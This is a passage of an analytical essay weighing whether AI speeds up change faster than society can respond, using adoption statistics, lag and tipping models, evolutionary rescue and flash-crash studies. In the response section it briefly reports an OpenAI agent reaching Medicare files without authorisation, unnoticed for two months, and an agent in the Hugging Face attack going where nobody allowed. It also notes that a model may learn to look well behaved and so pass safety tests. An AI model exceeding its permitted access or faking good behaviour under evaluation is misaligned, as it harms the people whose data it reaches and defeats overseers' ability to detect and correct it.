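Some other numbers people cite measure activity. Cunningham and colleagues quote Anthropic figures showing that the lines of code each of its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This does not show that the company did eight times as much research, because AI may write longer programs, or ones that people would not have bothered to write.

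Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can yet do the less routine part of the work. An August 2026 essay in their collection *At a glance* is titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest why engineers could feel four times as productive while research advanced less.

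Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. If AI became superb at optimising code but no better at running a warehouse or comforting a patient, its algorithms could improve ever faster without economic growth speeding up. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but allow that a narrow system might discover something, such as a way of learning from far fewer examples, that made it broadly capable too.

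Progress in AI also depends on things outside the laboratory. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects. If AI still needs more computing power to improve, such opposition can slow its progress.

### Use

In its Economic Index report, Anthropic (2025) argues that people have adopted AI unusually fast. It says that 40 per cent of US employees reported using AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023, and that the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two. It says AI spread quickly because it is useful, works on the phones and computers people already had, and can be used by anyone who can type or speak. Anthropic sells AI and has reason to present it as a success, but it also concedes that, as with earlier technologies, use is still concentrated in a few regions and a few tasks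 within companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of users is a poor measure of how much people use AI or what they use it for. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40 per cent of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saves about a quarter of the time in the hours when people use it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40 per cent of all working hours to raise productivity by 10 per cent.

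They also give little weight to the famous chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. It compares ChatGPT with services that were slow to start for other reasons, such as social networks, which are little use until your friends have joined. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors were using AI, but this included transcribing their dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Both examples are now fairly old, and models have improved a lot since.

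Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples counts partly against them. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that people learn slowly. But they also report that GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to think, dramatically increased the use of these models. By changing a default setting, OpenAI spared users from having to learn when to choose a thinking model. A supplier can do this when users overlook a menu option, but a new default doesn't remove obstacles such as licensing laws or a hospital's liability for mistakes.

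Companies have taken up AI more slowly than their employees have. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), cites Census data showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms, though it may happen sooner because new technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The Census figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 40 per cent, because a survey of firms can count a corner shop and a bank equally, and employees often use AI on their own initiative.

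### Output

Software ought to show the effects of AI first, since programmers took it up early and a computer can test much of their work. In a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

This is close to what the normal-technology view predicts. Someone still has to decide what a program should do, review it and be responsible for it, and users have no more time than before. Some of the gap may be delay, because code written this spring may not reach customers until next year. Releases are also a crude measure, since a release can be anything from a new product to a corrected spelling mistake. But more coding was evidently not enough to produce much more software that people wanted to download.

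AI's effects are even less visible across the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives may not notice small effects, and AI agents could do little useful work for much of that period. Still, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That is tiny next to Hanson's 50-fold speed-up, in which the economy would double every four months and grow more than 500-fold in three years.

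AI researchers expect a long gap between capability and its use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, compares two answers from a survey led by Katja Grace. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it shouldn't be taken literally, because framing the same question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, and the date for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey.

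### Is the response speeding up?

Nobody has an index that measures how fast people notice and correct problems with AI, so the only evidence comes from individual cases. In one discouraging case, an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government did not find out until September. If time horizons were still doubling every four months, the best models would have been able to handle tasks about 70 per cent longer by the time the government found out.

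The delay had two parts. Better monitoring could shorten the time before OpenAI noticed, and AI could do much of that monitoring. A legal deadline might shorten the time before the government heard, but a better model would not, because that step depended on a company disclosing something embarrassing. In 2026 a leading AI company could still take about two months to learn what its own agent had done. This case isn't evidence that response has become slower, though, because companies also took months to discover break-ins long before there were AI agents.

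The case also counts against the idea that slow adoption protects people. The Australian government could not slow down or regulate an agent it didn't know about. Hospitals can take ten years to decide whether AI should prescribe medicines, and use that time to find out what goes wrong, but their caution has no effect on an agent that someone else is running.

In August 2026, Anthropic provided an example of AI speeding up the response to AI, which is the most direct answer so far to the worry that people respond at a fixed speed. Its automated alignment researchers are AI agents that study how to make AI systems do what people intend. If this works, safety research could accelerate along with AI, and the gap between the two need not widen.

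A company's work with its own agents is still far from making society respond faster. Agents are most useful where a computer can score the result. Much of alignment is hard to score, because a system that has learned to look well behaved may pass the same tests as one that behaves well. The rejected results in Kirgis and colleagues' two cases suggest that agents could produce convincing experiments faster than people could check the conclusions. Developers would still have to act on the findings, perhaps by delaying a profitable model. The same skills can also speed up work on making AI more capable, so automated research narrows the gap only if safety gets a large enough share of it.

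### How much has sped up

The clearest acceleration is in AI capability, which has been advancing about one and a half to two times as fast as before 2024. AI research has probably sped up too, but nobody has measured well by how much. The share of American employees using AI doubled in about two years, around two and a half times as fast as the internet spread, by Anthropic's comparison. Companies have been slower. Software releases have risen by less than a third, and most executives report no effect. There is no good evidence that governments respond faster than they did.

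These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy well. The further a measure is from the laboratory, the smaller the change, as their stages predict. But this is early evidence for a forecast about decades, and the figures would look much the same in 2026 if adoption were about to take off. Hanson's thousand years of change in a decade may still happen, but so far no such change has begun outside the laboratories.

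Their account of safety is separate from their account of the pace of change, and they say a person can accept either without the other. They think people can keep AI under control without first aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The Medicare files and the attack on Hugging Face both count against that. In each case an agent went where nobody had authorised it to go, and the harm happened without people first having to learn new habits or reorganise a company.

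The same unevenness therefore supports the speed view, but in fewer areas than its supporters usually claim. The support is strongest for cyberattacks and other things that AI systems can do by themselves, where capability has been doubling in months and detection can still take months. It is much weaker for values, family life and politics, which change only as people change what they do. The figures on use and output there show little sign yet of a century of change happening in a decade. Both views would be harder to defend if AI began to make decisions for companies and governments on a large scale, because adoption would no longer move at a human pace and the people responsible for noticing mistakes would have handed over much of that job too.

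## Whether compression alone can change an outcome

A two-month delay in noticing what an AI agent has done matters because the agent can do so much in that time. If detection sped up as much as the agents did, they would do no more before somebody noticed than slower agents would. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that history as a whole would likewise turn out the same if everything sped up equally.

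Let x be the state of the world and f(x) the speed and direction of its change, so that dx/dt = f(x). If every process runs k times as fast, the equation becomes dx/dt = k·f(x). If x(t) solves the first equation, x(kt) solves the second. The world therefore passes through the same states in the same order, and reaches in one year the state it would otherwise have reached in k years.

An epidemic shows the difference between uniform and uneven acceleration. In the simplest standard model, if each person infected early in the epidemic infects two others before recovering, about 80 per cent of people eventually catch the disease. If infection and recovery both become ten times faster, the epidemic ends ten times sooner, but about 80 per cent still catch it. If people infect each other twice as fast but recover no faster, each early case infects four others and about 98 per cent catch it.

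The result also holds for events that depend on chance, provided the chances per year rise by the same factor as everything else. But it doesn't hold if anything continues at its usual rate, as harvests, pregnancies and radioactive decay do. Uniform acceleration would have to speed up all of these, along with clocks and human thought, so nobody could notice it. Anyone who claims that AI makes change too fast therefore needs to specify what the change is too fast for.

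### A response that lags

Suppose that technology changes at speed v and that laws, habits and safeguards follow it. The lag is the distance between the safeguards people have and the ones they now need. People close this gap at rate r, so they correct more per year when they are further behind. If technology speeds up k times and the response doesn't, the lag L follows dL/dt = kv − rL. A total change of D takes D/(kv) years, and by the end of it the lag is

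(kv/r)(1 − e^(−rD/kv)).

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. They are based on a v of 1 unit a year and a D of 100 units, so the change takes a century at the original speed.

| Speed-up (k) | Time taken | Final lag if r = 0.2 | Final lag if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 years | 43 | 17 |
| 100 | 1 year | 91 | 75 |

Responding three times as fast helps a lot when technology moves ten times as fast, but much less when the whole change takes a single year. If r rose tenfold along with k, the lag would be 5 again, as under uniform acceleration.

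In this model, the lag grows smoothly with speed, so faster change is worse only by degree. The lag is also temporary, and people end up in the same place at either speed. Once technology stops changing, the lag halves about every three and a half years. After the ten-year version, it would take about 11 more years to fall to 5, which was its level for nearly the whole century in the slow version.

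Compression does not necessarily do more harm in total. If we add up the lag over time, including the years of catching up, and count a lag of 10 for one year the same as a lag of 1 for ten years, the total is D/r, or 500, at any speed. If harm is proportional to the lag, a century of being slightly behind is as bad as a couple of decades of being far behind. If harm rises with the square of the lag, the ten-year change does about six times as much harm as the hundred-year one. Many harms probably grow faster than the lag. A hospital that is one bed short for a hundred days can put a patient in a corridor, but if it is a hundred beds short for one day, people may die.

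This is a good reason to dislike haste, but it doesn't yet establish a difference in kind. A difference in kind would require a limit beyond which correction fails and people don't catch up later.

### Rate-induced tipping

If you put a small nail on a table and slowly move a magnet underneath, the nail follows. If you move the magnet too fast, the nail stays behind and won't catch up even after you stop. The magnet travels the same distance both times, and the nail could have rested above it at any point along the way.

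Mathematicians call this *rate-induced tipping*. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a paper on climate change, distinguishes it from two other ways a system can suddenly leave its usual state. Conditions can reach a level at which that state is no longer stable, or random shocks can knock the system out of it. In rate-induced tipping, the usual state remains stable throughout but shifts faster than the system can follow.

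Only this last kind of tipping supports the claim that speed alone can change where a system ends up. If the danger lies at a certain level, slow change will reach it too. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about institutions that no longer need people concerns a danger that depends on level, not speed.

The simplest model that Ashwin and colleagues use adds a *tipping radius* to the lag model. The system follows its moving target as long as the lag stays below this radius, and tips when the lag reaches it. Suppose the radius in the invented example is 20. At four times the original speed the lag stays just below 20, but at five times it reaches about 24, so the critical rate, the speed at which the system starts to tip, lies between the two. If the system responded three times as fast, the critical rate would rise to about 12 times the original speed. A total change of less than 20 units could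 not tip the system at any speed, because the lag can never exceed the total change.

In that model the radius is an assumption. Ashwin and colleagues also give an example where it follows from the way the system responds:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, with λ rising at a steady rate.

Here μ is a fixed positive number and λ describes the changing conditions. As x falls behind, the pull towards its target first strengthens and then weakens, much as it does for the nail. The pull can never move x faster than μ. If conditions change more slowly than μ, x can follow them at a constant distance, but if they change faster, the gap grows without limit. The critical rate is therefore exactly μ for a system that starts in its usual state.

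Someone who had only watched this system cope with small lags would overestimate how fast a change it could keep up with. Near its target, the pull increases in proportion to the lag. If this held all the way to the point of no return, the critical rate would be 4μ, four times the true value. Likewise, a regulator may handle slightly outdated rules well but very outdated ones much worse, perhaps because its staff no longer understand what they are regulating.

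But crossing a critical rate doesn't always leave a system in a new state. Ashwin and colleagues include a case in which the system has only one stable state and returns to it from anywhere if conditions stop changing. It can still tip while conditions are changing, but the result is a long detour. For a society, that detour could be a decade of disorder, or something that kills everyone before the return begins.

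### Critical rates in evolution

Evolutionary biologists have a better-developed theory of such limits, because they want to know how fast an environment can change before a species dies out. Lynch and Lande set out the basic model in 1993, and Bürger and Lynch extended it in 1995. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain how it works:

1. A trait such as body size has a best value, which moves by a fixed amount in every generation.
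2. The population starts at the best value. Selection is weak there, so the population begins to fall behind.
3. Selection gets stronger as the lag grows, until the population evolves as fast as the best value moves. The lag then stays constant.
4. At that lag, individuals leave fewer surviving offspring than they would at the best value. This cost grows roughly with the square of the speed of environmental change.
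5. If the average falls below one surviving offspring per individual, the population shrinks. It then loses genetic variation, which slows its evolution further, and extinction usually follows quickly.

The limit in this model comes from the need to reproduce. A population can follow the environment for a very long time, with a slight lag, as long as the environment changes more slowly than the critical rate. If it changes faster, even the best-adapted individuals fall too far behind and the population dies out, although it could have survived the same total change at a slower pace.

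The critical rate is proportional to the amount of genetic variation and to the square root of the population's maximum growth rate. Doubling the variation doubles the rate of environmental change a population can withstand, while doubling its maximum growth rate adds only about 41 per cent. Individuals can also adjust during their lives, for instance by breeding earlier in a warm year. This raises the critical rate because less genetic change is needed, although the ability to adjust may have drawbacks.

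Very weak selection can be dangerous too. If being slightly off the best value barely reduces success, the population falls far behind that value before selection is strong enough to move it at the required speed, and by then its average success may be too low. Kopp and Matuszewski call this a "slippery slope". Something similar could happen to a government that responds only to serious harm, because it would do little about a growing problem until the problem was large.

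After a single sudden change, the population may shrink at first, but its target then stays still, so a large enough population can adapt and recover. If the target keeps moving, a population that has fallen too far behind cannot recover. By this reasoning, a short burst of very fast change followed by calm might be easier to survive than a permanently faster pace, unless the burst does irreversible damage.

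Recent simulations suggest that the limit is low. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) simulated about 120,000 populations with characteristics drawn from studies of wild species. It found that a typical species can sustain a change of no more than about 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, where the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ in the trait. Bürger and Lynch had estimated about 10 per cent, but thought the limit could be as low as 1 per cent.

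Only 5.1 per cent of the simulated populations kept up for the full 240,000 generations. Most of the simulated environments changed far faster than the sustainable rate, so this result doesn't mean that 95 per cent of wild species are doomed. The median population lasted 141 generations, which is probably an overestimate because the simulation restored each surviving population to full size in every generation.

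The limit applies to change per generation. A population that changes by 3 per cent of a standard deviation per generation needs about 33 generations to move by one. That takes about 33 years if a generation lasts one year, but over 800 years if it lasts 25. Warming that is slow enough for an insect to adapt to can therefore be too fast for a tree.

Pagel and colleagues warn that a population can change steadily and seem to be keeping up while it falls further behind, until it suddenly collapses. A rising number of AI laws would likewise be poor evidence that a government is keeping up, because AI may be changing faster than the laws. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* sets out to compare a population's actual lag with its *critical lag*, the lag at which it only just replaces itself, but nobody has measured either lag for a society.

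It is also unclear what would correspond to extinction for a society. People can replace a failed government and copy a better one from abroad, but an extinct species leaves no survivors to adapt. In the evolutionary model, a smooth increase in speed can produce an abrupt difference in outcome. To apply the model to AI, someone has to identify something that societies need to keep correcting themselves and that a large enough lag would destroy. A legislature's independence from the people it regulates might be one example.

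### Risk per year and risk per step

Speed can also affect the chance of a catastrophe without any sharp limit. Suppose that the *hazard*, meaning the chance of catastrophe per year, is c·v^a, where v is the speed of progress, c is a constant, and a measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. A fixed amount of progress D takes D/v years. Adding up the hazard over those years gives

c·v^a × D/v = c·D·v^(a−1).

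If a is below 1, going faster makes the journey safer, because the shorter exposure more than makes up for any extra danger per year. Speed makes no difference if a is exactly 1, and makes the journey more dangerous if a is above 1. A sum of H converts to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). The table shows the chance of catastrophe at ten times the speed, assuming it were about 10 per cent at the original speed.

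| a | Summed hazard compared with the original speed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a tenth | 1% |
| 0.5 | about a third | 3% |
| 1 | the same | 10% |
| 1.5 | about three times | 27% |
| 2 | ten times | 63% |

In the earlier example of ten nuclear close calls, a tenfold speed-up doubled the risk of each one, which corresponds to *a* ≈ 1.3.

Different dangers have different values of a. Economists call the danger from existing nuclear weapons a *state risk* because it depends on how long people live with the weapons. Here a is 0, and anything that brings effective disarmament sooner helps. A *transition risk* comes from taking a step, such as the first test of a new weapon. If each test is equally dangerous whenever it happens, a is 1. If people who hurry run more tests at once and check each less carefully, a is above 1.

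Real progress probably involves both kinds of hazard, in which case an intermediate speed is safest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly hazard is 0.4 per cent from existing dangers plus 0.1 per cent times v², where v is the speed of progress and today's speed is 1. The hazard for each unit of progress is then 0.5 per cent at today's speed, 0.4 per cent at twice that speed, 0.5 per cent at four times, and just over 1 per cent at ten times. On these figures, someone could favour faster progress than today's and still reasonably oppose a century of progress in a decade.

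The formula compares speeds over the same amount of progress, so it doesn't cover a permanent stop. If all the danger comes from new steps, stopping permanently is the safest choice because people never take the later steps. A slowdown doesn't give this protection, because people still take every step.

### "Existential Risk and Growth"

Economists have used this reasoning to argue for going faster. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology, so a = 0. Each level may be more or less dangerous than the one before, but the world has to pass through all of them. Moving faster reduces the time spent at each level, which reduces the total risk.

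They argue that if the hazard never falls towards zero fast enough, a catastrophe is eventually certain, whatever the speed of development. If it does fall fast enough, survival is possible and acceleration makes it more likely, even if the hazard rises in the short run. Stopping at today's level of technology would leave today's hazard in place forever. Returning to the technology of 1924 would not help either, they write, because the world would largely have to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the past century.

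This first model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. While people are poor, they accept new dangers because extra consumption matters a lot to them. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they spend heavily on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. This pattern is the paper's *existential risk Kuznets curve*, named after the economists' idea that pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer. For the hazard to fall fast enough, the benefit of a 1 per cent rise in consumption has to shrink as people get richer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think standard estimates support this.

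The effect is modest in their example. They assume a risk of catastrophe of about 0.1 per cent a year today and growth of 2 per cent, which gives humanity about a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is roughly the benefit of skipping ten years that each carry a risk of a little over 0.1 per cent.

In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an early draft objected to the model, arguing in effect that *a* is not 0. The reader expected the hazard to drop almost to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. The reader also expected a huge, sudden boost in growth to be very risky, but the model made it almost perfectly safe.

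The 2024 version allows for this by letting the hazard also depend on the speed of progress. Its exponent ζ plays the role of a here. Without any safety policy, acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1, as in the simple formula. If the planner is already making good safety decisions, faster progress leads to more spending on safety, which raises the threshold. With the paper's standard values for the other inputs, the threshold is above 2.

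That higher line depends partly on the model's assumption that one sacrifice for safety can cover every experiment running at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects people from many biology experiments at once. But every laboratory needs its own safety equipment, so simultaneous experiments in ten laboratories need ten sets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model exaggerates the savings from running experiments simultaneously, and that the effect of acceleration on transition risk remains ambiguous.

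Both models also leave out much of what worries people about AI. The first assumes that every cause of danger and safety accelerates together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a case in which safety improves with time at a fixed pace, however fast technology advances. They calculate the hazard by multiplying a growing technological danger, (1 + t)^k, by a factor that falls as safety improves, 1/(1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all future time, which leaves about a 14 per cent chance of survival. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, the sum is infinite and the chance of long-term survival is zero. The hazard falls every year in both cases, but in the second it falls too slowly, so people could lose their chance of long-term survival without ever seeing conditions get worse.

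The policy model assumes that governments make the best trade-off between consumption and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, and cite other researchers who think current policy is far from optimal. Their model also has no policy lag, because its planner reacts immediately. If a government took ten years to pass a safety law, acceleration would bring forward some of the dangers of a richer future without the caution that would have come with it.

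Finally, the result concerns only whether a catastrophe ever happens, and people also care about when. If the hazard settles above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, but it may come after 10,000 years or after 100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that growth accelerations raise the hazard in a world run by highly capable AI that does not mitigate the risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in such cases without changing the eventual outcome.

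Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in the abstract of a revised version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took this as support for rapid progress in general and told executives that risk "is outrun". But 2PM also quotes a passage from the paper in which faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, the safest speed is above zero but finite, and it could be slower than today's.

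### Learning before speeding up

Gan (2026) applies the same accounting to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A capable model adds some danger for every month it exists, and each advance to a stronger model adds a separate danger. Slowing down alone prolongs the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. In Gan's model, delay is useful because safety research builds up knowledge that protects people from every later model.

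Gan's example covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. Without added protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the total would be about 17 months. Full-speed development takes only 18 months and needs a large share of the same computers.

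The company could instead spend up to a year on safety research and then develop its models along the original path. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for further safety research. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent under this plan, compared with 75 per cent if the company goes at full speed from the start.

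These percentages are only as good as their inputs, which come from the judgements of the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. But the comparison separates the effects of speed and order unusually well. Development is equally fast in both cases, taking 18 months once it begins, but in the second case the company avoids most of the danger by doing the safety research first.

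### What the speed view has to show

AI's speed alone isn't enough to support the speed view. Its defenders also need to name a process that won't keep up, such as safety research, legislation or people's ability to understand what AI systems are doing, and explain why AI won't speed that process up too. This much would show that the lag will grow.

People who claim that speed changes the outcome need one of two further arguments. They can identify a lag from which people could not recover and give some reason to think that AI will exceed it. Or they can argue that haste makes each step more dangerous, by enough to outweigh the shorter time spent at risk. The second argument is easier to defend because it doesn't need a precise limit, but in most cases it supports only a difference of degree.

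The same standard applies to earlier accelerations. Suppose the move to industry sped up change in general as much as it sped up growth, about 60 times. With the invented figures from the lag model and no faster response, the lag would have risen from 5 to about 85 out of 100. Since industrial societies continued to function, either their response sped up too or they could tolerate very large lags. The spread of schools, newspapers and professional civil services is some evidence of a faster response. Anyone who argues that AI is different has to explain why a similar improvement won't happen this time, or why it won't be enough.

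Past success doesn't prove that there is no critical rate. A driver who has taken a bend safely at 30, 40 and 50 km/h knows only that the limit is above 50. Similarly, the industrial revolution can't show either that a tenfold speed-up from here would be safe or that the limit is close.

History is even less help in estimating how strongly the risk of human extinction depends on speed. Before 1945, the extinction risk from technology was close to zero at any speed. Since then it has been real, but the world economy has not sped up by anything like the factors in dispute, so the value of *a* for human extinction remains a matter of judgement.

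## Cases in which the speed of a change was varied or measured

The best test of whether speed alters an outcome would be to put many copies of one society through the same change at different speeds and compare the results. This is impossible with societies, but biologists can do it with bacteria. Studies of markets, jobs and history are weaker tests because the cases they compare usually differ in many ways besides speed.

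### Bacteria and a rising dose

*Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate of environmental change* (Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which hundreds of populations of the bacterium *E. coli* were grown in rising concentrations of the antibiotic rifampicin. The concentration ended at the same level but rose at different rates, and populations were more likely to survive if it rose slowly. Biologists call it *evolutionary rescue* when a population that would have died out recovers because resistant variants arise and spread.

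Part of the reason is that a fast rise leaves fewer chances for a useful mutation. Suppose resistance arises once in every 100 million cell divisions. A population that goes through a billion divisions before the drug becomes lethal will produce about ten resistant cells. If a faster rise leaves time for only ten million divisions, the population has about a one in ten chance of producing any.

A fast rise can also prevent some forms of resistance from evolving. A strain might need two mutations to survive the full dose, the first of which protects it only up to half that dose. If the dose rises slowly, bacteria with the first mutation outgrow the others, and the second mutation then has a large population in which to arise. If the dose jumps, bacteria with only the first mutation die before the second can arise. Both mutations would then have to appear in the same cell at once, which at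 the rate above would happen about once in ten thousand trillion divisions.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether real bacteria face this obstacle. They engineered strains with every combination of the mutations found in bacteria that had evolved under slower change, and measured how well each strain grew at different doses. Some of the resistant types could not have evolved under rapid change, because the intermediate strains could not tolerate the doses they would have met.

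This is the clearest evidence that speeding up a change can by itself alter the outcome. The bacteria faced the same drug at the same final strength, and how fast the drug reached that strength determined both whether a population survived and which kinds of resistance it could evolve. A larger population could partly make up for having fewer chances to mutate, but it would help much less when the intermediate steps toward resistance are fatal.

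*What is Evolutionary Rescue?*, a short online review, cites four other studies, published between 1991 and 2011, as evidence that slower change can leave populations better adapted or cause fewer extinctions. But in some models of populations spread over several habitats, a population is more likely to survive by adapting when all the habitats deteriorate quickly, particularly if individuals migrate a lot and compete strongly. This is probably because, when deterioration is slower, unadapted individuals from the habitats that are still healthy keep crowding out the resistant ones.

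The researchers kept raising the dose whether or not the bacteria were coping, so the experiment is a better guide to attacks by AI agents than to changes that happen only as people adopt them. Collapse may also come without the patterns in a population's fluctuations that ecologists look for as warning signs. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* explains that these patterns do not appear beforehand when the rate of change causes the collapse.

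### Crashes faster than a person can react

In stock markets, machines already act faster than people can follow. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 such events, more than a dozen per trading day. Some lasted only 25 thousandths of a second.

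Johnson and colleagues claimed that the market starts to behave differently at about the speed at which people can no longer take part. They examined the distribution of event sizes, starting with the longest events and gradually adding shorter ones. Events that lasted over a second fitted a *power law*, a pattern common in ordinary price movements, in which large changes are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion. The fit broke down once they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities nobody can notice a signal and physically respond in much less than a second. Johnson and colleagues inferred that people help to set prices above this threshold and that machines alone set them below it.

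Johnson and colleagues explained the change with a model in which traders look at recent price movements and choose among a limited set of strategies. If each trader remembers the last *m* movements, there are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. With 100 traders and a memory of nine movements, there are 1,024 strategies, so few traders make the same move at once. With a memory of three, there are only 16, so the market is crowded: about six traders share each strategy and often buy or sell as a group. Doubling the number of traders doubles the size of the price swings in the crowded market, but raises it by only about 40 per cent in the uncrowded one. Johnson and colleagues reasoned that very fast programs have to be simple, and that a market of such programs is therefore crowded.

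In this model, speed does harm by making traders behave more alike, so the suggested remedies add traders who behave differently instead of slowing everybody down. Adding traders with random strategies would shrink the swings by up to about 30 per cent, and adding traders who do the opposite of the crowd could shrink them to roughly a tenth of their size.

Johnson and colleagues measured the events, but the link to human reaction time is an interpretation. One could probably find some human benchmark anywhere between half a second and a second, and they needed a separate explanation for why crashes and spikes had different thresholds. They suggested that most traders own shares and so react faster to a fall. The test is also weaker for longer events. The data contained about ten times as many events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as events lasting 900 to 1,000, and none longer than 1,500.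 A small sample can fit many patterns, so the good fit above one second may come partly from having few events to test. However, Johnson and colleagues reported that other statistical measures showed the same transition, and they conceded that distinguishing between rival explanations might require data on who made each trade.

Later evidence points to a more ordinary cause. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) used almost the same definition to study 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 100 in 2021, with 81 stocks in both groups. They compared the results with their group's earlier work on 2007 and 2008. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from American Airlines, which had 444 events in one day as people who had bet against the stock rushed to buy back shares.

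In many of these events, a single jump in the best available price accounted for most of the movement, and the largest jumps tended to follow very little trading. The gap between the best buying and selling prices also widened before the event began. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that many crashes start when traders cancel their standing offers, leaving an empty stretch in the list of prices, and an order then trades at a price beyond it. People can cancel offers as well as machines can. The events also clustered just after the main session opened and after it closed, when there are usually fewer standing offers.

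Henrichs and colleagues found similar patterns throughout, even though people still did a good deal of the trading in 2007 and 2008 and programs did almost all of it by 2021. This is rough evidence against the idea that a market run by machines produces a new sort of crash. Speed still matters, because a gap that lasts half a second closes before any person could fill it. Henrichs and colleagues don't rule out other mechanisms.

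It is even less clear whether these events changed where the market ended up. Some prices bounced back after a single trade, and it was generally clear within the first 50 to 100 trades whether a price would recover almost fully or only in part. Johnson and colleagues noted that the ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and compared the events to tiny cracks that appear before a fuselage breaks. But the banking crisis may have caused the events by making bank shares unstable at every timescale.

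Larger and slower crashes have been no easier to explain. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, five minutes of trading by people and machines disrupted the whole US market. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, official investigators struggled to isolate individual causes of that crash and of a smaller one in US government bonds in October 2014. The official report on the bond market found no "clear, single cause".

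### Slowing the use of a technology

Economists have studied the speed of change mostly through its effects on people who lose their jobs. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) asked whether a government should slow down a change that will eventually make everyone better off. Their model divides the economy into "islands", each a kind of work. A new technology arrives on some islands and gradually gets cheaper, which lowers wages there and raises them everywhere else. Workers leave the affected islands at a steady rate, because finding a new job or learning a new skill takes time.

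Lehr and Restrepo derived that the government should tax the technology at first and then phase the tax out. The tax should be higher when the technology cuts wages sharply, when the affected workers have to cut their spending heavily, and when many of them have not yet moved to other work. It falls to zero in the long run because everyone has moved by then. If the government could identify exactly who had lost out, it could compensate them directly and would not need to tax the technology. But that is difficult, and Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that a US scheme for workers displaced by trade paid out less than one extra cent for each dollar of income they lost.

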